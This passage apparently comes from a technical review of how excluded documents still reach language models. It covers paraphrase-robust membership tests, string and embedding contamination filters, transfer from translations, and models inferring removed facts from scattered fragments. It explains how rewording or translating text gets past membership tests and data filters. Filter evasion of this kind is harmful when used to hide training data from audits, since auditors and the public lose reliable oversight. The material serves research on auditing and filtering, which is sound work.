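Ertan and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases scored highest because varied wording makes the model less likely to overfit to particular phrases, which would fit the evidence that rewording makes facts easier to extract. But two of the three judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, had also written paraphrases for the training data, so they may have given higher scores to answers in a style like their own. The advantage also didn't hold on general web pages, where the model trained on the originals did better, by 51.6 to 49.4.

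The grades come from the low-rank models, the same ones whose membership scores fell so far. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing lowers the score, but it does not show that much knowledge remained when the score fell. Lee and colleagues' pretraining run, in which a model learned from retellings alone, is better evidence of learning.

### How stable a score should be

Ertan and colleagues have copyright trials in mind, in which a judge can't see the training data and the developer may have paraphrased it. They argue that a membership score is only reliable evidence if it barely changes under rewording that keeps the meaning. Let $A(x; f)$ be the score of a text $x$ on a model $f$, and let $T(x)$ be any rewording of $x$ with the same meaning. They call the test robust if, for some tolerance $\varepsilon$,

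$$|A(x; f) - A(T(x); f)| < \varepsilon$$

Suppose the threshold for declaring membership is 0.50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If the cracker page scores 0.60, every faithful paraphrase of it must score above 0.55 and so gets the same verdict. If the page scores 0.52, a paraphrase could score below 0.50, so the auditor should treat the result as ambiguous.

Any score with a limited range meets the requirement if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is large enough, but then nearly every verdict is ambiguous. The requirement is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the usual distance between a score and the threshold.

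The definition also differs from the experiment in that it involves rewording the text that the auditor tests and keeping the model fixed, while the experiment reworded the training text and always tested the original. The two are connected, because a model fine-tuned on a paraphrase presumably gives that paraphrase a high score. If the same model gives the original a low score, two texts with the same meaning have very different scores, and the test isn't robust.

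A harder problem is deciding which texts have the same meaning. Ertan and colleagues require the two texts to score high on an automatic measure of similarity. They also require that swapping one for the other in training changes the model's usefulness, as graded by the judges, by no more than a set amount. The model trained on the originals differed by 3.3 points from the model trained on paraphrases, but by only 1.7 points from the base model, which was trained on neither. Any tolerance wide enough to accept the paraphrase-trained model would therefore also accept the base model. The usefulness requirement will do little to identify texts with the same meaning until someone has a better measure of what the model learned.

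A test that was perfectly robust to paraphrase would give the cracker page and a faithful paraphrase almost the same score. It could help establish that the recipe was in the training data in some form, but never that the baker's own page was, which is what document membership means in the strict sense.

### Pooling scores over many paraphrases

Ertan and colleagues suggest a remedy in which an auditor could write many paraphrases of the target document, score each one, and combine the scores. They haven't tested this and leave it for future work. Some of the paraphrases might resemble the version in the training data, and averaging would also cancel some of the noise from any single choice of words.

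Pooling is very effective across different documents, where Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs. But paraphrases of one document aren't 13 separate pieces of evidence, because they share its subject, its facts and whatever else makes it unusually easy or hard to predict. If each score has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two of them have correlation $r$, the average of $m$ scores has standard deviation

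$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{m}}$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $\sigma\sqrt{r}$ and never goes below it. Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for paraphrases in a membership test. If it were 0.5, even an unlimited number of paraphrases would reduce the noise by less than a third. Starting from an AUC of 0.58, the average after low-rank fine-tuning on paraphrases, pooling would bring it to about 0.61. Thirteen unrelated documents with the same starting AUC would bring it to about 0.77. (Both figures assume normally distributed scores and an equally strong signal in each text.)

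The auditor could instead take the highest score, in the hope that one paraphrase comes close to the training text. But the highest of 100 scores is large for non-members too, so the auditor would also need 100 paraphrases of each comparison text. The same language model should write all of them, because machine-written text tends to have low loss whether or not the audited model trained on it.

Pooling also changes what the test measures. The paraphrases vary in phrasing but contain the same facts, so an average over many of them depends more on the facts. That average would rise if the model had learned the recipe from the newspaper column, which the test is meant to detect, but also if it had learned the same quantities and baking time from another baker who had never seen the page. With a hazardous document, the auditor would also have to ask a language model to rewrite dangerous text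 many times and then keep all the copies secure.

### Tests based on meaning

Another option is to widen the definition of membership to include texts close in meaning to the training texts. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Really is a Member?* that membership tests remain unreliable under such a definition. Changing which texts count as members does not make a loss score sensitive to meaning.

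A different kind of test seems to cope better with paraphrase. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains the model further. The auditor gives it the beginning of a text and uses reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble either the real ending or endings from other texts. The other endings are included to avoid simply teaching the model the answer. The auditor then samples new continuations and measures how much of the real ending they reproduce. The idea is that a model can reconstruct a text more easily if it has trained on it, much as a model relearns forgotten facts faster than it learns new ones.

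In the cleanest comparison, Yin and colleagues randomly divided olympiad mathematics problems into members and non-members. They compared the usual case, where the training and test wording match, with a case where one is a paraphrase of the other.

| Method | AUC, same wording | AUC, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, adaptive version | 0.705 | 0.685 |
| Reconstruction, basic version | 0.671 | 0.694 |
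| Loss compared with a reference model | 0.703 | 0.601 |
| Loss alone | 0.537 | 0.496 |

The reference-model score lost half of its advantage over guessing, close to what Ertan and colleagues found for their ratio score after low-rank fine-tuning. Reconstruction lost little or nothing. Its AUC was even higher on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, at 0.86 in both cases. However, the AIME members date from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so differences between the years may account for some of that result.

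This method tolerates paraphrase even though it scores reconstructions by word overlap. Yin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.813 with a reward based on word overlap, 0.788 when a language model judged similarity of meaning, and 0.769 when they compared embeddings. They think a model can more easily learn to exploit a meaning-based reward without reconstructing the text. Perhaps the extra training helps the model put content it already has into the required words, which would explain the tolerance for paraphrase, but they don't test this.

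An AUC of 0.685 is still low. If the scores are roughly normal, the test catches about 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. It also requires permission to train the model, so in practice it suits open-weight models.

Yin and colleagues call the looser rule "soft membership", and consider false positives less worrying under it because text with an equivalent meaning can contaminate a benchmark just as well. That is reasonable for exam questions, since a model trained on a reworded question still has an unfair advantage. For an excluded document, a positive result could justify a closer look at what the model knows, but it wouldn't show that the developer had broken a promise to leave out the document itself.

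Tests that use only the model's written answers, and no token probabilities, may depend on wording just as much as tests that use those probabilities, even though they appear to measure meaning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that has the model continue a text many times and counts how much of the real continuation appears in its answers as matching runs of words. The paper compares this test with DE-COP, an earlier multiple-choice quiz in which the model must pick the original passage from among paraphrases of it. A model trained on one of those paraphrases might well choose it and so fail the quiz, although it knew the content.

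*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a test of meaning. Its method, PETAL, uses the similarity in meaning between individual tokens, which paraphrasing hardly alters, according to the paper. This kind of robustness calls for some caution, because paraphrasing also changed the AUCs of three ordinary scores by no more than 0.01 on four pretrained models. Those AUCs were between 0.40 and 0.64. The ordinary scores don't measure meaning, and probably reflected so little memory of the wording that paraphrasing had nothing to remove.

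The test in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) relies on meaning rather than wording. It asks the model about an entity, such as a person, in several different ways and measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning. Five answers give ten pairs, and a classifier uses the ten similarities to predict whether the entity was in the training data. The answers should be more consistent if the model has learned about the entity than if it is guessing.

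A model could also give consistent answers without having trained on the document. If it had trained on hundreds of other cracker recipes, it might say "about twelve minutes" all five times it was asked how long to bake rye crackers. The baker's page would then seem to be in the training data because its advice is ordinary. The same could happen with a hazardous document whose content is standard in its field, where a positive result would mostly reflect how widely others had published the same information.

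## How much paraphrases and translations teach, and how few of them matching finds

A developer that holds its own training data can search it for reworded versions of a document and delete them, so it doesn't have to infer anything from membership scores. Researchers have measured how well such searches work and how much a model learns from the versions the searches miss, but mostly with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) rather than hazardous papers.

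Benchmarks are a useful stand-in for hazardous documents because developers try to remove both from training data. Training on the test questions inflates a model's score, so developers try to delete every copy beforehand. If some versions remain in the training data, researchers can use the scores to measure how much the model learned from them. They can also publish the questions and the versions that were missed, which nobody could responsibly do with hazardous text.

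*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all their training data for 8-grams shared with benchmark questions. The worst dataset had matches in only 0.026% of its documents, but the report acknowledges that a paraphrased or translated question "will not be found". Because string matching misses such questions, Nvidia added a second method for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which compares embeddings and has a language model judge the closest pairs. Nvidia used it only on post-training data, the text used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

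### What text matching misses

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that matching can miss paraphrases. One of its examples is a school maths problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version the ducks "produce" the eggs and she "consumes" three, but the answer is still $18. The two versions share at most four words in a row, so a rule that looks for ten shared tokens in a row finds no match.

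That rule missed every reworded question in the three subjects tested, and every Chinese translation. The result was nearly guaranteed because the procedure rejected any rewording that an overlap check caught. It shows that matching can fail completely, but not how often it fails on paraphrases people write for ordinary reasons.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for semantic duplicates of test questions. They counted a training text as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the one was enough to solve the other. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 GB of text. For each question, they took 100 of the closest texts in each of five datasets and had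 Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge every pair. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that passed.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-competition tasks, and for 100% of those in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. One MBPP exercise is to calculate the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a three-line function in another programming language. Another is to find the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a string of binary digits. Its duplicate is to find the stretch with the largest sum in a list of numbers, which is the same problem if each zero counts as +1 and each one as −1.

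They then ran published cleaning methods on the pairs they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs caught | MBPP pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

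The combined row for MBPP includes two tools made for comparing code, which caught about 0.2% each. All the methods together missed 89% of the CodeForces pairs and more than 99% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team had already cleaned this data, which probably removed some of the easiest copies, so the methods would do somewhat better on raw text.

Most of these pairs are less alike than a document and its paraphrase. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted them by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs were different problems with the same underlying algorithm. Paraphrases in the same language made up 10% and 19%, respectively, and translations into another human language only 1.6% and 1.0%. A further 15% of the CodeForces pairs were nearly word-for-word copies. All the methods together caught a smaller share than that, so matching must have missed some very close copies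 too.

The 76% for CodeForces is less certain than the 100% for MBPP. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, so they call their figures lower bounds. But the statistic is also very sensitive to false positives, because a problem counts as duplicated if even one of its 100 candidates is judged a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of candidates, 63% of problems without a duplicate would appear to have one ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). The recheck by the stronger model reduces this risk, but its standard was loose: it accepted a training problem that gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. These errors matter little for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

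Exact copies can also get through. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's post-training data, even though the Olmo team reported the model's score on that benchmark. The team has since fixed the error. It had good reason to keep those questions out, and it published all its data for others to inspect, which is more scrutiny than most developers of hazard filters face.

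### Searching by meaning

Embeddings find many of the pairs that matching misses, but they are not reliable enough to use for deleting text without a further check. In the Olmo data, 60% to 85% of candidates with similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and the share fell gradually to almost nothing at about 0.35. Any threshold would therefore either miss many duplicates or delete many harmless texts.

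Yang and colleagues found that results also depend on the embedding model. One model that handled English paraphrases fairly well failed almost completely on Chinese translations, with F1 scores between 0 and 0.18. (F1 combines the share of true pairs that a method finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) A multilingual model found the translations but scored 0.11 on reworded questions about US history. Shortlisting candidates with embeddings and then having GPT-4 judge them gave scores of 0.94 to 0.99 on both paraphrases and translations.

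Liu considered embeddings too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors for their sample, which was almost entirely the 1% of pretraining data. At that rate, the full pretraining set of about six trillion tokens would take two days on roughly 800 processors, which is a lot for a university but not for a frontier developer. The judge would then have to read only a few hundred candidates per listed passage. A developer who wants to exclude the cracker recipe could find the newspaper column this way.

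### What models learn from the versions that get through

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions for 16 passes. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and its score on the school maths problems from 28.7% to 95.3%. They tested the model only on questions whose rewordings it had trained on, so the gains could come from learning those answers, getting better at that kind of question, or both.

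Spiesberger and colleagues separated the two by splitting each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original questions from both halves. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, they made duplicates by writing a new story around the same clues, sometimes with changes to clues that didn't affect the answer. For MBPP, they had a model write alternative solutions in Python. For both benchmarks, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 trained on.

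| Training text | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that weren't duplicates | – | 68.6% | – | 48.8% |

Before this training, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP. The table shows results for the MuSR duplicates with the most altered clues, but the milder versions gave almost the same results. Training on duplicates of half the mysteries therefore raised the score by about 20 points, both on those mysteries and on the other half. The score on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, didn't rise, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it from the start, so little can be concluded from that control. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks also raised the score on HumanEval, a different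 set of programming tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain wasn't limited to MBPP.

ZebraLogic followed neither pattern. Training on exact copies of half the test puzzles raised the score from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half and 43.4% on the other, but training on paraphrases barely helped. Training on puzzles that combined paraphrasing, shuffled clues and swapped categories lowered the score to about 28%. The researchers suspect that these changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles.

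For the last row of the table, they fine-tuned the model on the real, non-duplicate training texts with the closest embeddings. Neither score rose by more than the margin of error, which suggests that a shared topic isn't enough to raise scores. The MBPP result is more informative because the MuSR comparison tested distant texts. Olmo 3's data contains nothing much like a MuSR mystery, and the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

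### A realistic dose

The fine-tuning above used almost only duplicates. To estimate how common duplicates are in ordinary training data, Spiesberger and colleagues returned to MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates in the closest 0.1% of the data were duplicates. That is 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts, for each question. They then fine-tuned three base models for ten passes on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again after replacing 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A third run used four exact copies of each mystery instead.

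The table shows the gains in percentage points over the run without duplicates.

| Model | Semantic duplicates: same questions | Semantic duplicates: other questions | Exact copies: same questions | Exact copies: other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 38.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 37.7 | 11.7 |

Training on semantic duplicates of some mysteries raised scores by 10 to 11 points on other mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. The Olmo result is the weakest (p = 0.037). It appeared only late in training, and part of the gap arose because the run without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

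After training on exact copies, both Qwen models answered 99% or more of the copied questions correctly, but only 66% and 75% of the others, so they had largely memorized the answers. With semantic duplicates, by contrast, two thirds to three quarters of the gain also appeared on questions that had no duplicate.

Calling this dose "natural" is generous, because the rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are common on the web. The natural rate for the mysteries was zero. All 125 mysteries had duplicates in the training data at once, so murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training examples. Few hazardous documents can have enough retellings to account for one in every 2,500 training texts.

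### Task types and facts

A murder mystery contains everything needed to solve it. Remembering who did it in one story doesn't help with the next, so a model that improves equally on both halves must have learned how to work through stories of this type. It learned this partly from reasoning written by Claude. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the reasoning, scores were four to five points lower.

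The oven temperature for the rye crackers is different, because a model that has learned fifty other cracker recipes can guess it well but can't know that this baker chose 190 °C unless some text gives the figure or lets the model work it out. The MuSR gains aren't evidence either way on whether paraphrases teach facts, because the mysteries have no outside facts to learn. Lee and colleagues' pretraining run on retellings is better evidence that they do. The MMLU scores from Yang and colleagues also support this, since practice with the format is unlikely to produce so many correct answers in 57 subjects.

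The MuSR result is more worrying than a result about facts would have been, because methods may be harder to remove. A developer can at least try to remove specific values by finding every text that includes them, but a model could learn a way of solving a type of problem from other worked examples of that type. If a developer deletes the baker's page, the repost and the newspaper column, the model can still learn how to rub butter into flour from any shortbread recipe. If the dangerous part of a document is a technique like this, removing the document and all its paraphrases may change little. The developer would have to remove everything that teaches the technique, for instance with a subject filter.

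The miss rates for string matching apply to hazardous text more directly than the gains from training on paraphrases and translations do. String matching works the same way on a scientific paper as on a programming exercise. A long paper offers more chances for a match, because a retelling may quote a sentence or copy a table, but matching would still miss retellings that copy nothing.

### Training on translations

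Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated the test sets of three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages. For each language and benchmark, they trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on the translated questions for 36 passes, then tested them on the original English questions. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

| Language of the training questions | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science) | MathQA (mathematics) |
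|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the questions | 63.8% | 60.8% | 42.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 73.3% | 94.0% |
| Italian | 79.9% | 79.9% | 93.1% |
| French | 79.2% | 74.9% | 95.1% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 56.2% | 86.6% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 46.2% | 81.7% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 66.3% | 84.1% |
| German | 65.3% | 61.2% | 88.2% |

What the models learned from translations carried over to English best in mathematics, perhaps because most of the answers are numbers, which are written the same way in all these languages. On the science questions, training in Chinese or Korean lowered the English score. Yao and colleagues blame poor translations, which Llama 3 itself had produced.

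Three existing detectors largely failed on the translations. The first checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled order. It flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, and with that many tests, a result that strong would appear by chance about one time in eight. The second hides an answer option and has the model fill it in. No model succeeded more than 8.2% of the time, and the best score came from a model that had never trained on the questions. The third measures how much of the answer options a model can write from memory. On MMLU it detected the Llama model trained on the questions in English, which scored 73% against 10% for the one not trained on them, but the models trained on translations scored below 5%.

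Yao and colleagues then built a test that replaced each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This should make a question easier, because the new options are usually irrelevant. On MMLU, the untrained Llama model's score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%, but the model trained in Spanish fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and the one trained in French fell from 79.2% to 36.5%. The trained models had apparently learned to recognize which answers were correct somewhere in the benchmark, without firmly connecting them to the questions. The gains in the table therefore overstate what these models knew, and anyone who uses a published set of questions to test a model for hazardous knowledge could be similarly misled.

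In a January 2026 follow-up, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad used much lighter training. They fine-tuned four models on English material plus none, a tenth, half or all of the test questions in Arabic. English MMLU scores rose with each increase in the share of Arabic questions.

| Model | No Arabic test questions | All Arabic test questions |
|---|---|---|
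| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Results were mixed on XQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114. One of the two English detectors moves the answer options and tests whether the model has memorized an option's old position, and it gave a strong signal only for Llama. The other, Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, worse than guessing.

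Abbas and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers in English, Arabic and French, which should agree more often after training on translations. For Gemma, agreement rose from 27% to 85%. But Gemma answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so it was probably giving the same wrong answer in all three languages most of the time.

The score gains are also hard to interpret. Adding the Arabic questions increased the total amount of training, and there were no held-out questions, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Gemma began below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may come from practice in choosing an option. Even so, the experiment supports Yao and colleagues on the main point, that training can change a model's English answers without an English-language detector finding anything.

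### How little crosses over in pretraining

Both studies trained finished models repeatedly on a small set of questions. When researchers trace individual facts through pretraining, far less crosses from one language to another. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, they trained bilingual models from scratch with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents in each language. They then fitted a line to the accuracy in language A,

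$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of documents in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much a foreign document adds, as a fraction of what a native one adds.

In a model with 360 million parameters, the average ratio was 0.9% between English and Arabic and 1.9% between English and Russian. In a 7-billion-parameter model it was 5.9% for English and Arabic, so a hundred Arabic documents taught the model about as much in English as six English ones would have. The main obstacle seems to be how few tokens the languages share. When the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, the model transferred no knowledge between them. Token overlap would help explain why Spanish, Italian and French raised Llama's English scores on MMLU more than Chinese, Korean and Japanese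 did, although German doesn't fit this pattern.

The ratio varies. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), small models trained on synthetic languages recalled between 40% and 100% of facts across languages. They did well only if they developed a shared internal representation of the languages early in training.

Real facts also transfer poorly between languages, especially obscure ones. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a small English model on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts. On five-way multiple-choice questions in Persian, the model was right about 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. For subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data, its accuracy was close to that of a model with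 no Persian training.

A Persian or Arabic translation of an obscure hazardous paper would therefore probably teach a model little that it could use in English. But the model may still know the content in the language of the translation, and a user can ask in that language and translate the reply. A developer who tests for hazardous knowledge only in English would miss this, so developers should test in every language in which the training data might contain a version of the document.

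Oji and colleagues also tried a narrower deletion, like one a careful developer might make from a list of dangerous facts. They removed only the Persian sentences that contained both the subject of a fact and its answer, such as Albert Einstein and Princeton, where he died. Accuracy fell from 46.6% to 40.0%, while an English model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, so about two thirds of the benefit of the Persian data remained. Removing all mentions of the subjects lowered accuracy to 32.4%, and removing a similar amount of unrelated text had no effect. They think the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences, with the subject in one and the answer in another.

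## Knowledge inferred from fragments spread over permitted documents

A model can learn a fact that no document in its training data states, if several documents together imply it. The Persian sentences that Oji and colleagues left in place are close to an example, but a reader could probably still have found the subject and the answer next to each other on a single page. In the harder case, different people wrote the fragments on different sites, and a developer would have no reason to delete any of them.

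Suppose a developer has removed every text that gives the oven temperature for the rye crackers. One remaining page mentions that the baker's crackers and oatcakes go into the oven together, and a forum post gives 190 °C as the temperature for that baker's oatcakes. A model that has learned both facts can work out the temperature for the crackers. Or the data might contain 200 comments from readers who each tried one temperature and described how brown their crackers were after twelve minutes. A model can work out the best temperature from the comments together, even though no single comment identifies it.

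This differs from mosaic memory, in which a model pieces together a passage from texts that share its wording. The forum post needn't share any wording with the recipe, and it helps only a model that can connect it to the other page.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the steps don't appear in its context window (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). The model may do the reasoning when it answers, as it could with the oatcakes, or some of it may happen gradually during training, as it could with the 200 comments.

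### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of inference during training in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether a model could recover a dangerous fact after a developer had removed every explicit statement of it. They fine-tuned models on many indirect observations of a hidden fact, then asked about the fact in ways that did not appear in the training examples. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. They call the ability to infer a fact in this way inductive out-of-context reasoning.

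In the best-known experiment, codes such as "City 50337" stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city. One distance, such as 11,800 km from Santiago, puts the coded city on a circle around Santiago. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third leaves only one. The researchers made the task harder by adding random errors of up to 200 km and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

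The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, for one pass each over 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per coded city. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. A model that knew the five cities but not which code stood for which would be right about 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. On a five-option question about local food, where the four wrong options came from nearby countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

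A model can learn a city's name from distances alone because linking City 50337 to Paris lets it predict every distance and direction from geography it has already learned, instead of memorizing each one separately. Every update that strengthens this link lowers the loss on many examples at once. Evans describes this as learning a way to compress the data. The fine-tuned models could also predict distances to faraway cities that were not in the training examples, with an average error of 283 km, so they had not just memorized those examples.

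Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them. The model did no better than the baseline at identifying the cities, and going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling memorized distances and combining them when asked. That seems right, although 200 examples are far fewer than the fine-tuned models trained on.

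### Where the inference fails

The other four tasks used coin flips, arithmetic and short computer programs. The results below are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Each training example | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | A distance or direction | The city behind a code | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | The outcome of one flip | How biased the coin is | Little better than the baseline |
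| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Good on most simple functions, poor on ones like 3x + 2 |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

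In the coin task, some models were trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence, so a model that can do it must have combined many examples. Every model was most likely to answer 80%, so a user who saw only that answer could not have told which coin the model was trained on. But this tendency was stronger in the models trained on the 80% coin, and the researchers could use its strength to correctly sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models.

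Results varied erratically between functions. GPT-3.5 gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having inferred x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why. Models also had trouble combining inferred functions. When asked to apply one function to the output of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though their training included such questions about other functions.

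GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on. On three of these, it was no better at predicting the training examples, so its advantage came from the inference. Larger models did not always do better, though. On the parity task, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better than the 70-billion-parameter version at stating the hidden values, but the larger version was better at using them in other code.

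Two details in the paper's appendix make the city result less impressive. Every prompt, in training and testing, stated that the codes stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The five cities are also all famous, because early trials with less famous ones failed. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. A hazardous document worth excluding probably contains something less well known than its alternatives, so a model might well infer a more familiar answer instead.

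### Recognizing which description fits

Models can also use facts from training to explain something they see in a prompt. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no demonstrations of these habits. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of the habits, and asked the model its name.

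After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so part of that figure reflects a general preference for the name. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A model first trained on the descriptions learned this style as well in four stages as a model without that training did in seven. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less and less often after the second stage. GPT-4o mini again showed no effect.

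The Pangolin experiment is weaker evidence about excluded facts than the city experiment, because the training examples stated that Pangolin speaks German and the models only had to infer which description applied. This kind of inference could still help someone who doesn't know what to ask. A user who describes pale, soft crackers might get an explanation based on a page about oven heat that they didn't know existed.

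### Combining facts when asked

A model that has learned two facts separately can usually combine them if it writes out the steps before answering. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in each pair were always in separate training examples. When the models could write out the steps, they did well on questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they knew both facts.

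Llama 3 8B did sometimes combine separate facts. It scored above chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and it had some success when it had learned one of them in ordinary pretraining. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, such as their favourite programming languages, it correctly answered about 20% of questions such as who created a person's favourite language. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

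Larger and newer models are much better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) reports results on questions that chain together real facts from pretraining, which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. One example asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium.

| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
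|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

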